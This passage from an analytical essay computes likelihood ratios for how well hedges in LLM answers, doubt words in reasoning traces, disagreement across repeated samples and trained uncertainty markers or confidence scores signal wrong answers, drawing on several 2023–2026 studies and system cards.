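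Fourteen of the questions were unanswerable as asked because they referred to multiple-choice options the models weren't given. The published error rates imply that these questions account for about 86 of the 518 errors. The paper doesn't report how often the models hedged on them. If the models never hedged on them, s on the remaining questions would be 30% instead of 25%.

The setup may have discouraged hedging too. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, and a hedge is easy to cut. Three of the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the two Gemma models ran with reasoning off. The ratios describe short answers from these five models in May 2026, pooled over full and shortened questions.

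### No signal on questions about MRI

*MRI-Eval* also covers closed models. Its free-text test put 1,365 questions, with their multiple-choice options removed, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The published accuracies imply that about 2,500 of the 5,460 answers (46%) were wrong, almost the same base rate as in Sadi and colleagues' data. Yet the AUROC for hedging was about 0.50 for every model.

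Difficulty varied widely between topics, which makes the null result more surprising. Opus 4.6 got 95.5% of the questions on tissue relaxation and contrast right, but only 26.6% of the 406 questions on operating scanners made by GE. If it had hedged every answer about operating GE scanners and no others, it would have hedged 298 of its 531 wrong answers and 108 of its 834 correct ones, for an LR+ of 4.3 and an AUROC of 0.72. That rule requires no knowledge of which particular answers are wrong, yet it would have done better than the model's actual hedges.

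The paper doesn't report how often the models hedged, and this affects what an AUROC of 0.50 rules out. For a yes/no hedge, a value that rounds to 0.50 means that s and f differ by no more than about one percentage point. If a model hedged 1% of its wrong answers and 0.1% of its correct ones, the AUROC would still round to 0.50, although LR+ would be 10 and LR− would be 0.99. The result is therefore strong evidence that unhedged answers deserved no extra trust, but if hedges were rare, they could still have been a sign of error.

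Grading errors don't explain the gap between the two studies. A person checked 136 of the automatic judge's grades and disagreed with 14. In 13 of those, the judge had been too strict. Even if the judge had wrongly rejected 15% of correct answers, hedges as informative as those in Sadi and colleagues' data would have scored about 0.55.

Flawed hedge detection is a more likely explanation. The analysis came after the main study, and the paper gives "maybe" and "possibly" as examples of hedges without a full list or any check of the detector's accuracy. If the detector counted routine caution in long technical answers as hedging, s and f would be closer together. The researcher also told the models to assume a particular GE scanner when a question didn't name one. On the affected topics, this cut the share of replies that declined to answer for lack of that detail from 1.7% to 0.07%, but these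 replies were abstentions and too few to matter much.

### Drugs that don't exist

Some errors come from questions with a false premise. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names by attaching real endings to meaningless stems, such as "dimicillin", which sounds like a relative of ampicillin. They asked models whether each drug was effective for a particular condition.

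Models often treated the invented drugs as real. For three of them, Mo and colleagues used another language model to judge whether those responses expressed any doubt about the drug. Between 66% and 98% expressed none.

Every response that accepts an invented drug is wrong, so the remaining 2% to 34% is the sensitivity for this kind of error. The analysis of doubt can't give a false-positive rate because it leaves out correct responses, which say that a drug such as dimicillin doesn't seem to exist. Including them wouldn't have helped much, because the judge counted remarks as uncertainty even when they belonged in a good answer, such as a suggestion that the name might be misspelled.

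Mo and colleagues also measured doubt in responses that accepted real drugs as real. This is a rough stand-in for f:

| Model | Doubt when accepting an invented drug (s) | Doubt when accepting a real drug | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 5.0% | 0.36 |
| Meditron3-7B | 33.6% | 41.9% | 0.80 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 27.1% | 28.3% | 0.96 |

All three ratios are below 1, so doubt was, if anything, slightly more common for real drugs. They aren't proper likelihood ratios, because nobody graded the answers about real drugs for accuracy, and some were wrong. OLMo, for instance, attributed the effects of another drug, naphazoline, to the antihistamine antazoline. Honest medical answers also contain phrases such as "may relieve symptoms", which a judge could mistake for doubt about the drug.

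Even so, the pattern fits Mo and colleagues' explanation of the error. The models whose internals they examined often inferred what a drug does from the ending of its name. An answer inferred this way can read just like one based on knowledge of the drug. Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed model in the comparison, expressed doubt in fewer than one in fifty of these errors.

### Asking models how sure they are

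Hedges were already rare in models' answers in 2023. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With a standard prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt, so at most 5% contained a hedge.

They then tried 48 other prompts. Most asked for expressions of certainty, and some asked only for step-by-step reasoning. On average, 20% of the answers contained wording such as "I'm certain" and 14% expressed doubt. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time.

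That figure is a predictive value, so it needs comparing with the overall error rate. Zhou and colleagues don't state that rate, but it can be estimated. If 20% of answers were confident and 47% of those were wrong, then 9.4% of all answers were both confident and wrong. They report that these made up 17% of all wrong answers, so about 9.4/17, or 55%, of all answers were wrong.

The odds of error were therefore about 1.24 overall. They were 0.47/0.53, or 0.89, for confident answers. Doubtful answers were wrong 68% of the time, which is odds of 2.1. Dividing by the overall odds gives the likelihood ratios:

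| Wording | Share of answers | Wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 20% | 47% | 0.72 |
| Doubtful | 14% | 68% | 1.7 |

If doubtful wording counts as a hedge, s is about 17% and f about 10%, so LR− is about 0.92. These estimates rest on the assumption that the published averages describe the same set of answers, and rounding alone could put the ratio for doubtful wording anywhere from 1.5 to 2.0. Still, the confident wording carried some information, though it looked less informative than it was because the questions were hard for those models.

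Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to such wording. They showed 25 participants trivia questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

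This suggests that people treat an unhedged answer as confident and a hedged one almost as a retraction. Neither reaction fits Sadi and colleagues' data, in which 40% of unhedged answers were wrong and 36% of hedged answers were right. Someone who relied on nine in ten of the unhedged answers would have accepted about 350 errors.

### What developers report about current closed models

The leading AI companies test their models for factual errors before release, but the tests described in two system cards from September 2026 don't record hedging. (A system card is the safety and performance report that a developer publishes with a model.)

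Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. Each reply counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. A wrong answer gets the same penalty whether it begins "I'm not sure, but" or "Certainly". One other measure in the card covers overly hedged answers, but it assesses evasiveness on controversial topics and doesn't test whether a hedge marks an error.

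OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and measures whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Errors are by design far more common in this set than in ordinary use, so even the base rate doesn't carry over to other questions.

Another test in the same card comes closer to measuring warnings. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a web search, disabled the search tool and checked whether the final message disclosed that search was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But the test doesn't show which answers were wrong, so it can't be used to calculate s or f.

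Neither card gives all four cells, and neither do *MRI-Eval* or Mo and colleagues. The closest substitute is Tao and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on plainly asked questions, but its AUROCs are based on graded confidence ratings and include abstentions, so they can't be used to calculate the two likelihood ratios for a hedge.

The Anthropic card does set an upper limit on the base rate of error, e. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. If it never abstained, 78.5% of its answers were correct and 21.5% were wrong. If it sometimes abstained, the error rate among its attempted answers was lower, so e is at most 21.5% on these questions.

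A lower error rate makes a useful hedge easier to achieve. In Sadi and colleagues' data, a hedge rate of 17% could cover at most 39% of the errors. If a model got 20% of its answers wrong, the same hedge rate could cover up to 86% of its errors, and LR− could be as low as 0.14. It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's model comes anywhere near that without its hedge rate. The hedge rate would set a limit on one of the two ratios, and coding the company's already graded answers for hedges would give both.

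## What reasoning traces and repeated answers show

Hedges are rare in final answers but common in the reasoning traces that many models produce first. A model may write "maybe it was the later treaty" halfway through a trace, settle the point, and then answer without a hedge. Anyone who can read the trace can use its hedges as a second test for error in the same answer. In the best data available, the absence of a hedge is the informative result of this test.

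*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) collected 5,455 usable traces from seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions with up to ten options).

They built a separate dictionary of hedges for each model without using the answer key. They asked four language models to list words that people use when unsure, and kept ten that most of the models agreed on, such as "possibly", "maybe" and "presumably". They then took 90 traces from each of the seven models and extracted every phrase of up to three words that appeared in at least nine of that model's traces. They added a phrase to the dictionary if software that compares meanings placed it clearly closer to the hedging words than to a list of checking words, such as "recheck" and "verifying".

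A quarter of the traces, 1,384, contained no hedge, and 1,330 of those led to a correct answer. Completing the table requires the overall accuracy, which Pandey and colleagues don't state. They do report that their full procedure, which declines to answer some questions, was right on 89.7% of those it answered, and that this was 9.2 points better than answering everything. Overall accuracy was therefore about 80.5%, which gives these approximate counts:

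| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged trace | 1,010 | 3,061 | 4,071 |
| Unhedged trace | 54 | 1,330 | 1,384 |
| Total | 1,064 | 4,391 | 5,455 |

The likelihood ratios, calculated from these counts, are:

- LR+ = (1,010/1,064) / (3,061/4,391) = 94.9% / 69.7% = 1.4
- LR− = (54/1,064) / (1,330/4,391) = 5.1% / 30.3% = 0.17

A hedge in the trace raises the chance of error only from 19.5% to 24.8%, while its absence lowers it to 3.9%. In decibans, the hedge gives 1.3 of evidence for error, and its absence gives 7.8 against. For the final answers that Sadi and colleagues graded, a hedge gave 3.5 and its absence 0.7. The absence of a hedge is the stronger evidence when s + f exceeds 1, and for the traces it is 1.65.

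### Why longer text reverses the asymmetry

Much of the difference could come from length alone. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing a hedge if the final answer is wrong and a 2% chance if it is right, independently of the other sentences. (These percentages are invented, and chosen so that the last row resembles the real traces.)

| Length of text | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
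| 1 sentence | 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 10 sentences | 40% | 18% | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 60 sentences | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.15 |

The model's tendency to hedge is the same in every row. A single sentence rarely contains a hedge, so the absence of one is almost uninformative. Most 60-sentence traces contain a hedge whether or not the answer is right, so a trace without any is unusual enough to be informative.

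In the real data, 75% of traces contain hedges and 19.5% of answers are wrong. At those rates, LR+ cannot exceed 1.46, so the measured value of 1.4 is close to the maximum.

In real traces, unlike the invented ones, wrong answers often follow longer reasoning, so a search for hedges may partly measure length. Pandey and colleagues found that length alone had an average AUROC of 0.70. Hard questions could have a similar effect by producing both more hedges and more errors.

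In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the correct ones with the incorrect ones, which controls for the question's difficulty. To control for length, they divided the number of hedges by the length of the response. In the two reasoning models they analyzed this way, words such as "perhaps" and "might" were still more frequent in the incorrect responses, so hedges carry some information beyond difficulty and length.

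Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from hedges and related words. It reached F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1, which combines precision and recall, depends on the base rate. If 76% of a model's responses were correct, a classifier that called every response correct would also score 0.86. These scores therefore can't be converted into likelihood ratios, and it is not clear how much the words help to predict correctness.

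### How far the ratios depend on overall accuracy

The 80.5% figure is an inference, but the percentages reported for the full procedure's first stage help check that it covers the same traces. That stage accepts every unhedged trace except the seven from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This leaves 1,377 of the 1,384 unhedged traces, or 25.2% of all 5,455 traces, and 1,326 of the 1,377 (96.3%) led to correct answers. Pandey and colleagues report the same two percentages. The procedure therefore seems to have run on all 5,455 traces, so the baseline for the 9.2-point gain should be the accuracy on those traces.

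Rounding in the published figures leaves LR− at 0.17. Even a much larger mistake about accuracy would not change the overall pattern:

| Overall accuracy | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.42 | 0.12 |
| 80.5% | 1.36 | 0.17 |
| 85% | 1.31 | 0.23 |

Chance adds about as much uncertainty. If the traces were independent, the 95% interval for LR− would be 0.13 to 0.22. The actual interval should be wider because all seven models answered the same questions.

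### An audit of the unhedged errors

Pandey and colleagues then re-examined the 54 unhedged answers that the benchmarks marked wrong. They attributed 30 to grading problems, such as a mismatch between "false" and "False". In another case, the model chose "period" and the answer key had "row number on periodic table". They judged another 16 questions ambiguous. That left eight real errors, and they put the accuracy of answers with unhedged traces at 99.4%.

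But they didn't re-examine the 1,010 hedged errors, so this is a case of differential verification. What the audit does to LR− depends on how many of those would also have been cleared:

| Assumption | Unhedged errors | Hedged errors | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 54 | 1,010 | 0.17 |
| Correct the unhedged errors only | 8 | 1,010 | 0.025 |
| Correct answers marked wrong at the same rate in both groups | 8 | 904 | 0.029 |
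| Same share of errors cleared in both groups | 8 | 150 | 0.20 |

The third row applies the rate of marking mistakes among the unhedged answers, where 46 of 1,376 correct answers (3.3%) were marked wrong. This would be reasonable if all the mistakes were capitalization mismatches like "false" and "False". The fourth row assumes that 85% of hedged errors were also correct answers marked wrong. That is surely too many, since overall accuracy would then be about 97%. But ambiguous questions and faulty keys probably produce more hedging, because there is reason to doubt an answer that isn't among the options. The true value is likely between the last two rows.

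The audit had other weaknesses. One person reviewed all the cases and knew that each was an unhedged answer marked wrong. Under the rules, the annotator could count a case as a real error only after ruling out a grading problem and an ambiguous question, which makes doubtful cases less likely to be counted as errors. Pandey and colleagues argue that the order of the rules has the opposite effect. Counting the 16 ambiguous cases as errors would triple the number of silent errors to 24.

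Nobody checked the 1,330 unhedged answers marked correct, either. If 1% of them were actually wrong, there would be 13 more unhedged errors, and the LR− of 0.025 in the second row would rise to 0.07. The uncorrected 0.17 is safer because it comes from applying the same answer key to both groups.

### Seven models and their dictionaries

The pooled ratio hides large differences between the models:

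| Model | Text searched | Traces with no hedge | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 3 of 31 |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 3 of 77 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Full trace | 30.2% | 9 of 233 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Full trace | 25.7% | 7 of 205 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 8 of 425 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 21 of 406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 3 of 7 |

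For the three commercial models, the program searched a summary of the trace because the provider releases only the summary. A summary can leave out hedges that were in the full trace, and 35% of summaries contained no hedges, compared with 18% of full traces. If a provider changed how it writes summaries, the likelihood ratios could change even if the model stayed the same.

Almost all of Gemini's summaries counted as hedged, which may be partly due to its dictionary. Pandey and colleagues chose each model's cut-off for admitting phrases by inspection, and Gemini's was the loosest of the seven, so its dictionary may include ordinary phrases that express no doubt. Whatever the cause, a test that is negative in only seven of 775 cases has no practical use.

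Pooling models can also make hedging look informative when it isn't informative for any single model. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and hedge at random. The first gets 5% wrong and leaves 60% of its traces unhedged. The second gets 30% wrong and leaves 10% unhedged. Each model has an LR− of 1, but the combined table gives 0.44 because an unhedged trace probably came from the more accurate model.

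Claude and Grok produced 60% of the unhedged traces but only 29% of all traces. If they were also more accurate than the other models, the 0.17 partly reflects which model wrote the trace. Without each model's overall accuracy, seven separate ratios can't be calculated.

Pooling can't explain the whole result, though. Pandey and colleagues also scored each trace by dividing the number of hedges by one more than the number of checking phrases, so a trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2. They calculated the AUROC separately for each model on each benchmark. All 21 values were above the chance level of 0.5, ranging from 0.64 to 0.84 with an average of 0.75.

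### Counting hedges instead of looking for one

Treating every trace with a hedge as the same result wastes information. Among the hedged traces alone, the ratio of hedges to checks still had an AUROC of 0.70. The full procedure uses this by combining the ratio with the confidence percentage that each model gave alongside its answer. It accepts the hedged traces with better scores and sets the rest aside. The published accuracy and coverage imply approximately these counts:

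| Group | Wrong | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 51 | 1,326 | 0.16 |
| Hedged, better score | 346 | 2,133 | 0.67 |
| Hedged, worse score | 667 | 932 | 3.0 |

The scored groups include Gemini's seven unhedged traces. The answers in the last group were wrong 42% of the time. A trace can therefore be a useful warning of error, though the stated confidence accounts for part of its usefulness.

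A shorter word list also changes the balance between the two results. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) studied full traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (about 9% correct) and the math set Omni-MATH (about 70% correct). They looked for words associated with lower accuracy in both models and on both benchmarks. The top four were "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard". They predicted an error whenever a trace contained any of the top five words.

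They tested this rule on equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and published the counts, so the ratios follow directly:

| Benchmark | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46/70 = 66% | 31/70 = 44% | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Omni-MATH | 317/517 = 61% | 160/517 = 31% | 2.0 | 0.56 |

Here positive and negative results carry similar weight, because s + f is close to 1 on both benchmarks. Five words appear in far fewer traces than a whole dictionary of hedges, so their absence is more common and less informative. The strong LR− in the SELFDOUBT data therefore comes from a broad search for any sign of doubt, and wouldn't apply to someone skimming a trace for "I'm stuck".

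These ratios probably overstate slightly how well the words detect errors, since the researchers seem to have chosen the words using the same collection of answers. Some of the words also describe a hard problem rather than doubt about the answer. The balanced samples make unflagged answers look much more likely to be correct than they were. On Humanity's Last Exam, 38% of the unflagged answers in the sample were wrong, but at the benchmark's real error rate of 91%, an LR− of 0.62 means that about 86% would be.

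Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tried a conventional list of hedges, including "could", "should" and "almost". In a typical trace, about 10% of sentences contained one of these hedges on Omni-MATH and about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. At a rate of 10%, a trace of 50 sentences would have a 0.5% chance of containing none, so a test that looked for traces without hedges would find very few. The researchers instead measured the share of sentences with hedges and found only weak correlations with accuracy, from −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH to −0.04 for Claude on Humanity's Last Exam.

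Even a carefully built list of words may not transfer to another model. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Oops, Wait* that the words that track correctness depend on how a model was trained but vary little with its size.

### Short explanations

Some models give a brief justification with an answer instead of a full reasoning trace. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts, such as restating a student's idea or pressing for reasoning, and briefly explain each label. They compared 30,300 labels with those of trained educators. Explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely as explanations of correct ones to rely on words such as "might" and "could".

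If that means these explanations were five times as likely as correct ones to contain a hedge, LR+ would be 5. LR− would still depend on how common hedges were. If 2% of correct explanations contained one, s would be 10% and LR− would be 0.92, as in short final answers. If 15% did, s would be 75% and LR− would be 0.29.

A classifier trained on all the words in the explanations caught 85.4% of the wrong labels, with an F1 score of 0.83. These figures imply that about 81% of the labels it flagged were wrong. If 30% of all labels were wrong, its LR+ would be about 10 and its LR− 0.16, better than any hedge test so far. If half were wrong, its LR+ would be about 4.

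However, the classifier had an advantage that a reader would not. Each teacher's remark had about three labels, and the researchers split the labels at random between training and testing. The classifier could therefore have been trained on one model's explanation of a remark and tested on another model's explanation of the same remark.

### Asking the same question again

When a model provides no trace, a user can still ask the question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a positive test result for error and agreement as a negative one. This takes more compute, since each repetition generates another full response. Pandey and colleagues found that disagreement in meaning across ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.74, about the same as the hedge ratio from a single trace.

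Asking a question repeatedly can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) measured how common such errors are in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. One question asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument, honors. The correct answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material about Ramesses II and named him in all five sampled answers.

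Julka tested three systems that all used GPT-4o-mini. The first retrieved passages by similarity to the question. The second searched a graph of linked facts and could fall back on ordinary passages. The third was a stress test that removed the fallback and several other aids. A wrong answer counted as silent if all five samples had the same meaning and a separate measure showed no spread among them.

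The sensitivity, s, of any test based on disagreement can be no higher than the share of errors that were not silent. Since LR− is at least 1 − s, each maximum for s gives a minimum for LR−. The last column shows what LR− would be if the samples also disagreed on a quarter of the questions that the system got right.

| System | Wrong answers | Silent | Highest possible s | Lowest possible LR− | LR− if f = 25% |
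|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 280 | 59% | 41% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Graph with fallback | 339 | 42% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Graph only (stress test) | 211 | 84% | 16% | 0.84 | 1.12 |

So five matching answers from the second system could at best cut the odds of error by a little more than half. That system got 339 of 1,117 questions (30%) wrong. Even if its samples had agreed on every question it got right, 15% of its unanimous answers would have been wrong. A test that compared only the meaning of answers might do worse, because the samples for some of the errors that weren't silent may have differed only in wording.

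In the stress test, agreement between samples could even be evidence of error, since LR− exceeds 1 if samples disagree on more than 16% of the correct answers. This seems to have happened on the clinical questions, where the spread of the answers had an AUROC of 0.23, far below chance. All 48 silent errors on those questions came after the search had returned nothing. The model then gave the same wrong answer from memory five times, while its correct answers tended to vary more.

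The share of silent errors also varied by subject. For the graph system with fallback, it ranged from 8% (one of 12 errors) on the clinical questions to 67% on a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, a format that leaves little room for disagreement.

Asking a question more times exposes relatively few additional errors. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, 79% of the passage-search errors were silent with five samples. If every wrong answer had been equally stable, 0.79⁴, or 39%, would still have been silent after 20 samples. In Julka's test with 20 samples, 68% were. Many of these errors are apparently so stable that more samples would rarely expose them.

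Julka also added other checks. An answer passed only if the samples varied less than the median for that set of questions, the retrieved passages didn't contradict it, and the graph connected it to the question. Of the 1,117 answers from the second system, 86 passed, and 79 of those were correct. The likelihood ratio for passing is (7/339) / (79/778), or 0.20, and for failing it is only 1.09.

Like an unhedged trace, a pass is uncommon and fairly reassuring, while the more common result provides little information. Pooling the questions makes this test look better than it is, too. More than half of the passes came from the clinical questions, which the system nearly always got right and which Julka had used to tune one of the checks. Without those questions, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.39.

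## How training changes the two ratios

The ratios so far describe models as their developers released them. Further training can make a model warn more readily, which moves its operating point and usually strengthens one test result while weakening the other. It can also make the model better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its correct ones, which is the only way to strengthen both results at once.

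### Why right-or-wrong grading discourages warnings

Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. At least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

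Their proof covers abstentions, and they leave wording such as "I would guess" to future work. Similar reasoning applies to hedges, though. A grader that scores only the answer gives "1648" and "I think 1648" the same score, so a model gains nothing by hedging. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers because they are hedged, as several language-model judges did in earlier tests, a plain guess scores best.

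Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting 0.09 points per error would reverse the ranking.

GPT-5-mini's abstentions were also informative. When told to guess because errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it usually abstained on 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and 27% of those it would have got right. Abstaining therefore has a likelihood ratio for error of about 2.7, and choosing to answer has one of 0.37.

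Penalties for wrong answers change when a model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of error is p, the expected score for answering is (1 − p) − L × p, which is above zero only when p is below 1/(1 + L). A model should therefore abstain above a 50% chance of error if the penalty is 1, and above a 10% chance if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues stated such penalties in the prompt to four leading models, which abstained more as the penalty rose but still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

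Judging models by accuracy alone can also lead developers to reject a useful warning system. In the same study, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% and correct answers from 71% to 61%. An accuracy leaderboard would show only the ten-point drop in correct answers, but the check caught about 68% of the errors and withheld 14% of the correct answers, for an LR+ of nearly 5.

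### A reward for marking doubtful answers

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded warnings directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to write a marker (the word "uncertain" in angle brackets) whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The marker works like a hedge, but a program can find it without interpreting any wording.

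They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the marker appeared anywhere in the response:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

(Responses with more than two markers lost up to 2 further points.)

A marker costs 1.5 points on a correct answer and saves 2 points on a wrong one. If the chance of error is p, the marker pays when:

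2 × p > 1.5 × (1 − p)

p > 1.5 / 3.5 = 43%

An earlier version of the reward gave 5 points for a correct answer without a marker, 1 for a correct answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with one and −1 for a wrong answer without one. Adding a marker therefore lowered the score by 4 points if the answer was correct and raised it by only 1 if it was wrong, so it increased the expected reward only when the chance of error was above 80%.

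The number of markers alone doesn't show that a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. About 53% of the final model's answers were wrong. A model with that error rate and no such ability would score best by marking every answer under the final reward and none under the early one.

### Comparing the two rewards

Guo and colleagues used 1,100 questions to compare both rewards with the untrained model, which had only an instruction to use the marker. They published s and s − f, and the ratios below are calculated from those figures.

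| Training | Accuracy | s | f | LR+ | LR− | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29.7% | 39.3% | 8.1% | 4.9 | 0.66 | 7.3 |
| Early reward | 48.7% | 61.2% | 16.0% | 3.8 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Final reward | 46.6% | 76.0% | 35.7% | 2.1 | 0.37 | 5.7 |

At each step, LR+ weakened and LR− strengthened, as they do when someone lowers the cut-off on a blood test. The untrained model's marker was rare and fairly strong evidence of error. After training with the final reward, the marker appeared on three-quarters of wrong answers and more than a third of correct ones. The sum s + f rose from 0.47 to 1.12, so the absence of a marker became stronger evidence that an answer was correct than its presence was that an answer was wrong.

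The change from the early reward to the final one raised s, but it also made the markers worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones. If the diagnostic odds ratio had stayed at 8.3, raising s to 76% would have raised f to about 28%, but f rose to 36%. In the 1,100 answers, the final model marked about 101 more wrong answers and 97 more correct ones than the early model. That fits a reward that favors adding a marker when the chance of error is above 43%.

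The change from prompting to the early reward is more plausibly an improvement in discrimination, since s rose by 22 points and f by only 8. But the diagnostic odds ratio hardly changed, and its 95% intervals overlap almost completely (4.8 to 11.2 before training and 6.2 to 11.0 after). Even the small rise may come from an inconsistency in the published figures. If f is calculated from the overall share of responses with a marker (40.0%), it is 17.7% instead of 16.0%, and the odds ratio is 7.3, the same as before training.

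Guo and colleagues call the gap between s and f the "separation gap". It rose from 31 to 45 points with the early reward, but a change in how readily the model used the marker could account for the whole increase. The gap depends on the operating point, and a test with a constant diagnostic odds ratio of 7.3 can have any gap up to 46 points.

Accuracy also changed, which makes the rows harder to compare. On a separate group of question sets, only 59% of the untrained model's responses ended with the required answer line, compared with nearly all of the trained model's. Many of the untrained model's responses that were counted as errors may therefore have been missing answers. The trained model sometimes wrote the marker in place of an answer. Those replies are abstentions, and counting them as marked errors raises s.

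For a reader, the higher accuracy mattered at least as much as the markers. The share of unmarked answers that were wrong fell from 61% with only prompting to 30% with the final reward. If LR− had stayed at 0.66, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered that share to 43%.

### Which of the published figures to use

The paper's headline result is "wrong coverage" of 88.2% (576 of 653), the share of wrong answers for which the system would search for documents before answering again. But the system searches only if the response contains a marker, and another table lists 649 marked responses, of which 76.9% were wrong. That makes 499 marked errors, so coverage was at most about 76%, which agrees with the s of 76.0% in the reward comparison.

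The figures for the untrained model are even less consistent. The table of marked responses lists 133 for that model, or 12% of the 1,100 questions, while the reward comparison gives 30%. Only three of the 133 were correct, which would make LR+ about 13 instead of 4.9. It is therefore uncertain how much the marker weakened during training.

The safest figures come from a test of whether the method also works on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because they give all four cells:

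| Model | Wrong, marked | Wrong, unmarked | Correct, marked | Correct, unmarked | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 14.4% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 1.8 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 28.6% | 2.3 | 0.40 |

Both models marked 73% of their wrong answers, so by that measure they are equally good. The difference is in the correct answers, of which Llama marked 41% and Qwen 31%. Llama's ratios are also weaker here than in the reward comparison, although the method and the number of questions were the same. Guo and colleagues report single runs and didn't formally test how much the results vary between runs. (The ratios also vary between question sets.)

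### Training a model to state its confidence

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to end each response with a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a stated confidence of c, the reward was 2c − c² if the answer was correct and −c² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is:

q × (2c − c²) − (1 − q) × c² = 2qc − c²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being correct, q. The expected reward is then q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

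The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% before training to 3.9% afterwards. If a confidence of 0.7 or below counts as a warning, s rose from 11.4% to 96.1%.

This impressive fall in confident errors doesn't show that the test improved. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 would do even better on this measure, though its warnings would be worthless.

Fortunately, the paper also sorts 500 questions by the trained model's confidence and reports how often the answers in each group were correct. Multiplying the two gives approximate counts, from which the ratios follow:

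| Stated confidence | Wrong | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 230 | 26 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 to below 0.7 | 114 | 68 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 or above | 14 | 48 | 0.12 |

(No scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5.)

Only about a third of the correct answers had a confidence of 0.7 or above. If any lower score counts as a warning, f is 66% and LR+ is just 1.5. But a high score divides the odds of error by more than eight. Before training, a high score could have reduced those odds by at most 11%, because LR− is never below 1 − s, which was 0.89.

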